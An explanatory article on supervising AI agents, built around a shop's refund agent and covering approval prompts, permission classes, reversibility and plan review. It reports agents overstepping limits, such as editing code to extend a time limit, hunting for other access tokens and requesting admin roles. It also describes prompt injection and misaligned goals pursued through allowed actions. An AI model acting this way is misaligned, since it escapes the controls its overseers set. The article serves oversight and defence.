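# Human oversight of AI agents: when to extend trust and when to step in

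## How an AI agent works and where a person can supervise it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal a person has given it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent looks something up, decides what to do, does it, checks the result and carries on, sometimes for hours. It may edit files, send messages or spend money along the way. Human oversight of agents means supervising that work so that people notice failures and can respond. Oversight begins before the agent starts, when someone chooses what it can access, and continues after it finishes. The person responsible for oversight is the supervisor, who is often also the agent's user.

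People use agents to avoid doing the work themselves, so a supervisor who checks every action saves little time. But if the supervisor checks nothing, they learn of mistakes from the people harmed. Most practical questions about oversight fall between these extremes and concern how much to let an agent do on its own and when to step in.

### One turn of the loop

An AI agent contains a language model, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, turns that text into action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that puts the steps in sequence, validates outputs and manages failures. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command, sending a message or paying a refund. The trace records the agent's steps, its tool calls and its stated reasons for them.

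For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers and issue refunds, with tools for finding orders, reading the returns policy, paying refunds, sending email and passing a case to a member of staff. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent observes by reading the message and calling the order tool, which returns an order number, a price and a delivery date. Next, it plans. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days, so the agent decides to refund the full price and then write to the customer. It acts by calling the payment tool with the order number and the amount, then checks the payment service's reply. If the amount is right, it moves on to the email. If the service returns an error, that error becomes the first observation of the next turn.

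Suppose the customer has two recent orders, and the agent uses the order number for the wrong one, a $400 coffee machine. None of the later steps looks wrong, because the machine also arrived within 30 days, the refund matches the price on the order, the payment goes through, and the email quotes a real order number. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a wrong ID among the small early mistakes that distort later steps, because the mistake stays in the agent's working state and the agent reuses it as if it were correct.

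Even a reliable agent is likely to make a mistake in a long enough task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, given that the steps before it succeeded, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A shop whose agent handled 1,000 such cases a day would see about 180 with at least one wrong step. At 100 steps, the chance of completing the task without error drops to 37%. Small improvements per step therefore make a large difference. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes 20 steps without error 98% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) builds on this by splitting work into the smallest possible pieces so that an agent can focus on one at a time.

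Real errors cluster more than the formula suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites evidence that failures concentrate at particular stages of a run, and that runs about to fail show warning signs beforehand. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the clustering in runs where people had labeled each step right or wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in general computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Newer models have since surpassed many of the ones used in these runs, so the base rates have probably fallen. The clustering matters more to a supervisor, because it makes one visible mistake a good reason to distrust the steps around it.

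An agent can recover from a mistake. In the same study, coding agents that had gone wrong still solved the task 72% of the time, against 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' environments. A coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is broken, even when its own reasoning has missed the problem. Without such a signal, failures are hard to notice. Across the two fields, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. The refund agent is probably closer to the computer-use agents, because a payment service will pay out on any valid order. The shop would have to build its own test, such as checking that the item on the refunded order matches the item in the customer's message.

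### The gap between goal, plan and execution

An agent can also get every fact right and still do the wrong thing. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh trace this to delegation, because someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to reach it. The model turns the goal into a plan, the tools turn the plan into actions, and either step can distort what the person meant. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap.

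Their clearest case comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of data to represent all the others. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the run passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

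In that case the agent carried out a sound goal badly. Passi and Singh also describe a more worrying failure, in a system called the AI Scientist from the company Sakana AI. Its testers had set a time limit on experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that may refund up to $50 without asking and pays a $120 claim in three parts. Each payment is within the limit, but the agent has refunded more than $50 on one claim without asking, which the limit was meant to prevent.

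Passi and Singh expect better agents to narrow this gap but not close it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because people grow complacent when it is nearly always right.

### Four points at which a person can intervene

Passi and Singh identify four moments when a person can review or change an agent's work. The easiest way to compare them is to ask what a person could have done about the coffee machine at each one.

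Before delegating a task, the supervisor chooses the agent's tools, limits and instructions. A rule that any refund above $50 needs approval would have held up the $400 refund, even though nobody had foreseen a mix-up between orders. At the planning stage, a person who reads "refund order 2217, coffee machine, $400" beside a complaint about a kettle can correct the mistake before any money is sent. During execution, the supervisor can refuse an action or halt the run, but may have only a second or two to do so. By the time the agent delivers its output, the supervisor has all the information, but the agent has already sent the money.

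Rolling back the agent does not reverse the refund either. Some agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a failed run can restart from an earlier state. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this restores only the agent's own state. Effects on outside services remain, and frameworks often keep no record of which ones have already happened, so a restored agent can repeat a payment. A supervisor who rolls back the refund agent to fix the first mistake could pay the customer twice.

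How much this matters depends on the share of actions that are irreversible, meaning nobody can undo their effects without unreasonable expense or effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. That average is a poor guide for a shop's refund agent, whose job is to email customers and pay them. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and revise work before releasing it, and Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

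### Approving, watching and reviewing

A "human in the loop" can be an approver, a watcher or a reviewer. An approver sees every action before it happens, and the agent waits for an answer, so the work moves only as fast as the approver does. The approver also becomes less attentive as the prompts pile up. A watcher lets the agent proceed and can stop it, but has to notice a problem in time. A reviewer reads the output and the trace afterwards, without time pressure but too late to prevent anything.

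As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer of its actions in advance and interrupt it more often. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions; by their 750th session, the share was above 40%. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic also found that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls on its public interface. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none. It also counts someone who only sent the first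 message the same as someone who approved a payment.

Watching an agent and correcting its mistakes afterward works less well for payments than for code. A programmer can usually revert a bad edit, but a shop that notices a bad refund even a minute late has to ask the customer for the money back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that mattered.

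*Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that customer service staff who took over chats that were technically beyond the AI agent preserved the quality of service, though this took a little more time. When the failure involved strong negative feelings from the customer, stepping in could fail altogether. A rule that hands over a chat only once the customer is angry therefore acts too late.

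A person can also step in without shutting the agent down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the process resumes. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while a group of children walks past, whereas an emergency stop button would end the maneuver. In the shop, someone could suspend payments for an hour to correct a pricing error while the agent continues to answer questions about delivery. Herrmann treats review as a precondition for intervention, since people cannot correct a problem they have not noticed.

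### The supervisor's own loop

The supervisor's work also follows a cycle, which engineers described long before language models existed. In the 1980s Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people who oversaw the computers controlling aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles instead of steering the machines by hand. This is called supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to managing staff. The supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

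The cycle has five steps. For the refund agent they might run as follows:

- **Plan:** decide which complaints to delegate and what a good outcome is.
- **Teach:** write the instructions and set the limits.
- **Monitor:** follow the payments and the cases the agent passes to staff.
- **Intervene:** suspend refunds when the total jumps.
- **Learn:** discover that the bad cases came from customers with two open orders, and require the agent to confirm the item from now on.

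Feedback travels through this cycle at different speeds. Small adjustments happen almost at once within monitoring, intervening leads back to teaching after a moderate delay, and learning reaches the next plan only after a long one. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. That separation is useful for an agent whose failed runs mostly end on a normal-looking step.

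The refund agent completes each turn of its loop in seconds, while the supervisor may complete theirs, by revising the agent's instructions, only once a week. By then, the agent has repeated any flaw in those instructions thousands of times.

The analogy with power plants has limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Sheridan's framework was developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. No instrument can show whether a refund was fair the way a gauge shows whether a tank is full. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested the framework's fit more directly by observing 19 experienced developers as they supervised coding agents on their own projects, then asking them to draw how they worked. Teaching at the outset had merged into planning, since a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. Checking finished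 work had become a separate review stage, after which developers chose whether to prompt the agent again or fix the problem by hand. Learning often meant updating the files that guide the agent on later tasks.

The developers also insisted on including waiting, a stage that Sheridan's cycle lacks. While the agent ran, some supervised other agents and one watched YouTube. The sample is small, and the researchers showed participants Sheridan's five steps before they drew anything, so some of the resemblance to his cycle comes from the study's design. That makes the departures from it more convincing. Waiting is the departure with the most serious consequence, because for part of many runs the person nominally monitoring the agent is doing something else.

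### Four conditions of effective oversight

Being in the loop therefore does not guarantee control. Passi and Singh name four conditions a supervisor must meet. Knowledge means understanding well enough what the system can do and how it tends to fail, such as knowing that the refund agent confuses orders. Observation means seeing the result and the steps and assumptions behind it, and being able to interpret them. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by restricting tools or requiring confirmation. Timely intervention means stepping in before errors compound.

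The last condition depends on the other three. A pause button in the shop's dashboard is useless to someone who cannot tell from the screen which order the agent is refunding. Passi and Singh argue that developers of agents nevertheless concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Raw logs do not provide that account, because they can be so long that hardly any user would read them. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

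This argument rests on fieldwork in a laboratory and a reading of earlier research, and nobody has yet measured how much each condition contributes. It still helps diagnose why a supervisor missed something, because not knowing about a problem requires a different remedy from having no means to act on it. Passi and Singh also conclude that a person who is accountable for an agent but lacks the time, authority or information to supervise it takes the blame for failures that others helped cause.

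### Levels of autonomy and the trust gradient

How much supervision an agent needs is partly a matter of choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They keep this apart from capability, meaning how well the agent performs. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, and a mediocre one can have a great deal if its task is simple and well bounded. Scales of this kind go back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role left to the user. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

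| User's role | What the user can do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Finds an order when a clerk asks |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Checks eligibility while the clerk settles the amount |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Proposes a refund and asks whether store credit would be better |
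| Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Pays small refunds alone and asks about large ones |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Settles every case itself |

The trust gradient is a scale of how much an agent may do without prior approval, and each step up requires evidence. In *The Trust Gradient*, AbuAlhaol (2026) bases the degree of supervision on how many systems an action affects, how easily someone can reverse it, and how many users it would hurt if it went wrong. He advises starting with human review of everything and giving the agent more freedom as it builds a track record. The essay is a practitioner's proposal, with examples from software and no measurements.

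Feng and colleagues describe the relationship between a user and an agent, and deliberately leave open which level is best. The gradient applies to each kind of action separately, so a single agent can be at several points on it at once. The refund agent might look up orders with nobody watching, pay $40 on its own authority, and wait for a person's approval before paying $400. Promotion on the gradient also depends on a record of performance, whereas a developer can move an agent from Feng and colleagues' approver level to their observer level by changing a setting.

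Feng and colleagues suggest one way to produce such evidence. An evaluator would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human involvement round by round until the agent reached a required success rate, and record the least help that was enough. They have not yet reported results from this test. They also point out that adjacent levels can be closer in practice than on paper. If a user can approve an agent's actions with a simple click, the agent's risks are similar to those of one that never asks. For example, a clerk who approves every $400 refund an agent sends is acting as an observer, even if the shop calls the role an approver.

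## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. People pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them, so the supervisor has to decide before the agent starts which actions need a prompt, which can go ahead without one, and which the agent should never take.

### Sorting actions into four classes

The supervisor first lists the agent's tools and everything each can do. A payment tool that refunds orders may also be able to pay any bank account, and the two abilities need separate entries. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) notes that coding agents usually set permissions for whole categories of tools. That is too coarse for a shop, where the same tool issues both $40 and $4,000 refunds.

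Next, the supervisor rates each action on the worst loss it could cause, whether anyone can reverse it, who else it affects, and whether someone entitled to authorize it has done so. Authorization is easy to misjudge. A customer who writes "send the money to my other card" has made a request, but only the shop can authorize the payment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar principle for the company's coding agent, where a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. This reviewer treats anything the agent chooses on its own initiative as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and it does not count a question such as "can we fix this?" as authorization.

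The ratings place each action in one of four classes: always allowed, allowed with a record, needs approval, or never allowed. "Never" means that the agent cannot take the action even on request, so a person who wants it done has to do it by hand. For the refund agent, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Worst loss | Can the shop reverse it? | Who else is affected | Authorized? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
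| Look up the customer's own order | Very small | Nothing to reverse | Nobody | Yes | Always allowed |
| Email a delivery date | A misinformed customer | No | Customer | Yes | Allowed with a record |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | $50 | Only with the customer's help | Customer | Yes | Allowed with a record |
| Refund more than $50 to the original card | Price of the order | Only with the customer's help | Customer | Case by case | Needs approval |
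| Refund to a different card | Price of the order, paid to a thief | No | The real cardholder | No | Never allowed |
| Change its own limits or delete its records | Every loss the limits would have prevented | Only after someone notices | Everyone | No | Never allowed |

The software should check each action against the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and send anything on neither list to a person, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends. That way, a person decides on any action that nobody thought to list. For banking, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends stating each agent's permitted and prohibited actions explicitly. It points out that an unsupervised agent that only reads records carries less risk, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer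 for one-click approval.

Writing the classes into the agent's instructions does not enforce them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file of rules. On tasks where two of the rules conflicted, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the experiment could not test whether the file changed what agents did at its security boundaries, so the study does not show how much written rules help.

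Enforcement outside the model is easier to verify. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) deliberately showed agents tools they had no authority to use. Across 25 runs of each of three scenarios, the agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 unauthorized actions, and the surrounding software refused every one. This was a prototype demonstration, and nobody was trying to get around the controls.

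### What counts as reversible

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". An action needs more than an undo button to be reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund meets only the first condition. The shop knows exactly what it paid, but the customer has to send the money back and may already have spent it.

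Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five levels and suggest a policy for each:

- **No effect:** the agent acts freely.
- **Restorable:** the agent acts, then notifies someone.
- **Compensable:** a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known cost, so the agent asks or draws on a preapproved budget.
- **Hard to recover:** the agent asks each time.
- **Irreversible:** the agent never acts on its own.

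They applied these levels to 536 tools that agents can connect to, and labeled 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. That 21% is far above the 0.8% of actual tool calls that Anthropic judged irreversible, partly because a catalog counts every tool once, however rarely agents use it. The labels also depend heavily on judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft label for 75, was more severe for 67 and was milder for only six. A supervisor's first list may well also be too lenient.

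Reversibility alone cannot determine an action's class. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, so a strict reading of the five levels would require the refund agent to get approval before emailing a delivery date. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same weakness, since it requires the agent to escalate every irreversible action, as well as any that exceeds a spending limit or in which it has too little confidence. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility does not replace a judgment of severity. A wrong delivery date does little harm, so the shop can reasonably let the agent send those emails without approval.

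### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, with examples from an internal log. Its automated reviewer blocks the action whatever the reason. Someone who sets permissions in advance has more options, and the best one depends on the reason.

**Overeager help** happens when the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident, a coding agent hit a login error and started searching settings files for other access tokens instead of asking. The refund agent might send $30 as a goodwill gesture to someone who only asked where a parcel was. Narrow tools work well here. If the payment tool requires an open return request, the agent cannot send that $30.

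**Honest mistakes** come from misjudging what an action will affect. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The refund for the coffee machine was the same kind of error. Permissions help by blocking access to wrong targets, for example by limiting the agent to orders that contain the item in the complaint. An approval prompt helps if it shows the complaint beside the order.

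**Planted instructions**, usually called prompt injection, are text that an attacker places where the agent will read it. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, and one could include a fake refund policy. Limits on destinations are the most useful defense, since an attacker gains little from a refund that can only go to the card used for the purchase. Limits can also be placed on where the agent sends information. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data outside, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18. It added only nine approval prompts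 across 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the other 11 attacks because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak, whereas most permission lists would class that as reading.

**A misaligned model** pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in this account that it had not seen this in practice, and it tuned its reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. Permissions cannot reveal such a goal, because a model could pursue it through individually allowed actions. They can limit the damage if the agent cannot change them. Anthropic's default rules therefore block the agent from disabling logs or editing its own permission settings, as does the last row of the shop's table.

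### When asking is worth the interruption

For actions that might need approval, the supervisor can compare the cost of a prompt with the loss it prevents. Suppose an action is wrong with probability *p* and a wrong action loses *L*. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the shop pays *c* for the interruption, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong actions, which is the detection rate. The errors that slip through still cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. Asking is cheaper when

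*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to ***p* × *L* × *d* > *c***.

Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and each prompt costs $2, or about four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. If the clerk catches 90% of errors, asking saves money on average when the possible loss exceeds $2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9), or about $222. If the clerk catches only 14%, the threshold rises to about $1,429. Both rates are realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated reviewer caught 89%. On a $400 refund, the $2 prompt prevents an average loss of $3.60 at the 90% rate but only 56 cents at the 14% rate.

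The shop's $50 limit looks too low by this measure. If the clerk catches 90% of errors, a $50 limit makes sense for an agent that gets about 4.4% of refunds wrong, as a new one might. False alarms raise the threshold. If the clerk also refuses 5% of correct refunds, and each refusal costs $10 in follow-up, a prompt costs about $2.50 and the threshold rises from $222 to about $277.

In the 1990s, researchers working on office software were already considering when a question to the user was worth asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, such as opening the calendar when the user did or did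 not want it, and weighted the values by probability to find the action with the highest expected value.

If LookOut can only act or do nothing, it should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold. For example, if an unwanted calendar causes one unit of annoyance and a wanted one saves three units of effort, the threshold is 25%. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability is in the middle range. Including this option produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Horvitz also let the values change with the user's situation, because an interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task.

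Horvitz's framework has no separate term for a person who approves without looking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a recent version for language models, doesn't have one either. Its agent escalates when the probability of an error times the error's cost exceeds the cost of a person's labor. This is the shop's rule with *d* set to 1, and it would put the threshold at $200 regardless of who answers.

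Their experiments are more useful for estimating *p*. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act or escalate. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Some preferred to act when they were right little more than half the time, while others escalated most cases even at 90% accuracy. Model size did not predict these preferences. Telling a model how serious an error would be and letting it reason first improved its choices. For GPT-5-mini, the share of correct decisions to act or escalate rose from 65% to 87%. Newer models have since overtaken these mostly small ones, but a supervisor can still estimate *p* better from a sample of past refunds than from the agent's stated confidence.

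When an agent asks a question also affects how much is lost, because the agent builds further work on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) placed confirmations partway through a task, using a model of how people find and correct errors. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, this reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

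### When the reviewer misses most errors

Under the cost rule, the shop should not ask the clerk to approve a $1,000 refund if the clerk catches only 14% of errors, because the prompt costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $1.40. But each of these refunds still carries an expected loss of $10, so a better check could be worth paying for. One that caught 90% of errors would prevent an average loss of $9, and the shop would save money if the check cost less than that. Such a check might show the clerk the customer's photograph next to the order, or have a second system compare the items before anyone sees the request.

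At larger amounts, the rule justifies asking even a careless reviewer, which can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the agent also pays suppliers, and a wrong payment would permanently lose $50,000. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is $500. Asking the careless clerk reduces it by $70, which easily justifies a $2 prompt but still leaves an expected loss of $430. Asking the careful clerk leaves $50. If losing $50,000 would close the shop, the payment belongs in the "never allowed" class whatever the expected loss, because the shop may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

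*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for the reviewer's reliability, in a model where a junior agent can hand its task to a more senior one. At the final step, the junior should escalate if its probability of being right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's probability of being right, *γ* is the penalty for escalating, and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. Escalating replaces the junior's answer with the senior's, so if the junior is right 99% of the time and the senior 95%, it makes a wrong answer more likely even when *γ* is zero. Similarly, a tired shop clerk who can rewrite refunds as well as approve them may replace correct refunds with wrong ones.

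### Making mistakes cheaper

A supervisor can also reduce *L* so that fewer actions need a prompt. Several methods for doing this come from software engineering, and they suit some of the refund agent's actions better than others.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, so the agent's permissions inside it can be much broader. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) let an agent run any shell command, meaning any typed instruction to the computer, but only in a sandbox without access to the web or stored credentials. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The refund agent can practice on imaginary orders in a sandbox, but its real work involves reaching customers and a payment service,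 so a sandbox cannot contain the consequences of that work.

Narrow credentials are easier to use in live work. The shop can give the agent a payment key that only allows refunds to the original card, for recent orders, up to a set amount. Even if an attacker takes over the agent, it can't use the key for anything else. It can still repeat a permitted refund many times, so the shop also needs to cap the rate and total amount of refunds.

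A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. For a refund, it could list the item, the amount and the last digits of the card, and the software could compare these with the complaint. This check lowers the chance that a wrong action goes through, so it reduces *p* in the formula more than *L*.

Backups reduce the loss from changes to the shop's own records, but restoring one can also cause damage. In the file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased a colleague's later work every time. Merging the versions preserved the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve. A shop that restored last night's order database to remove one bad entry would lose this morning's orders.

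Delay is probably the most useful method for payments. Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible but a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible. The shop can create such a window by holding each refund for an hour. If an automatic comparison of items cancels half of the wrong refunds in that hour, the average loss from a wrong $400 refund falls to $200. That is below the $222 threshold, so a prompt is no longer worthwhile, even with a careful clerk. The customer waits an extra hour for money that usually takes days to arrive. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the queue.

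### How standing permissions undo the scheme

A careful list of classes of action can fail within weeks, because most agents let users grant permission permanently. After approving the same command ten times, a person clicks "don't ask again" or writes an allow-rule, and every matching action then runs without a prompt. This causes trouble when the rule matches more than the person meant to allow.

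Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so permission to run Python is close to permission to do anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that broad.

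Some 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic released these figures to support replacing prompts with its automated reviewer, and they describe programmers, who can often revert a mistake. They still show that many users turn off prompts that interrupt them too often. Prompts for trivial actions therefore take up time and also encourage people to write rules that allow serious actions without asking.

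The software can make broad rules harder to create. In OpenCode, another coding agent, "always allow" applies to one form of a command, so approving a saved change to the code does not approve everything else the same program can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven such agents, found that OpenCode does this with a dictionary of about 130 entries. However, OpenCode follows the last matching rule, so a broad permission added later can override an earlier refusal. Claude Code's auto mode instead sets aside any rule it recognizes as allowing arbitrary code to run, though Anthropic concedes that no list of such rules will be complete.

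In the shop, the equivalent mistake would be for a clerk tired of approving $60 refunds to write a rule that always allows the payment tool. That rule would also cover the $400 coffee machine and, if the payment key allows it, a transfer to a stranger's account. A better rule would name the action, the destination and the maximum amount, and would expire after a month. The supervisor also has to compare the list of classes with the settings in force. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose written policy limits it to reading data, but whose credentials also let it make changes.

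## Agreeing on the task and the plan

An agent's permissions apply to every task it takes on. For each new task, the supervisor also has to decide what the agent should do within those permissions. The supervisor writes an instruction and then, if the task is large enough, reviews a plan.

### What a usable instruction contains

Suppose 300 complaints have piled up, and the shop's manager tells the refund agent to "clear the backlog." The fastest way to empty the queue is to refund every claim of $50 or less without reading it closely. Each payment would be within the agent's permissions, but together they could cost the shop $15,000. The agent could also close old complaints without replying. The manager has authorized the agent only to handle the complaints under the shop's usual policy, but an agent that takes an empty queue as its goal may infer much broader permission.

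Coding agents also go beyond what users ask for. In an internal case Anthropic describes, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The company also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The share in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower.

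A usable instruction covers the goal, the limits, what is out of scope, what counts as done, and when to come back with a question. For the backlog, it might read:

> Answer the 300 complaints from November, applying the returns policy to each. Refund up to $50 per order to the original card, and no more than $6,000 in total. Don't change any orders or contact anyone who hasn't written to us. A complaint is finished when the customer has a refund, a refusal with a reason, or the name of the staff member handling it. If the policy doesn't cover a case, set it aside, carry on with the others and add your question to a list for 3 p.m.

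Defining "finished" by what each customer receives stops the agent from emptying the queue by closing complaints unread. It also helps with an agent that stops too soon. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes ends a long task early with a list of what remains, or gives up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout.

It is hard to know how much detail to give an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Some spelled out things they thought obvious, such as which programming language to use, and still left gaps elsewhere. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent adds T but provides no way to set the length of the break. A manager who writes "refund damaged goods" could just as easily forget to mention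 postage. Several developers split tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, which left the agent less to guess.

### Reviewing a plan before work starts

A plan gives the supervisor a second chance to find those gaps. Many coding agents have a plan mode for this purpose. In Claude Code's version, the agent can read files and explore, but the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. xAI's plan mode keeps this review even for users who have turned off approval of individual actions. xAI recommends planning for ambiguous or high-impact work and skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renames.

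Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* sets out a typical review:

1. The agent reads the specification and proposes which files to change, in what order, and which tests will prove that the change works.
2. The engineer asks what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives the agent rejected.
3. They revise the plan until an engineer who has never seen the conversation could carry it out.
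4. The engineer approves the plan, or sends it to a senior colleague if the change is high-risk, and saves it with the code.
5. The agent does the work, and a reviewer later compares the result with the plan.

For the backlog, the refund agent might propose to refund 140 damaged items for a total of $4,900, send a $10 store credit to each of 90 customers whose parcels came late, and pass the other 70 complaints to staff. The instruction didn't rule out store credit, but the manager never intended to offer it and can strike that line from the plan. Without a plan, the clerk would have received a separate approval prompt for each of the 90 credits.

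*Designing For Agentic AI* (Yocco) recommends that an agent describe each step in plain language and let the user proceed, edit the plan, or handle the task themselves. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code, involves the user more in planning. It first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists its steps, which the user can rewrite directly or change by sending a message, and starts only when the user accepts the plan (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user may have information the agent lacks. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, the user can point out that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one.

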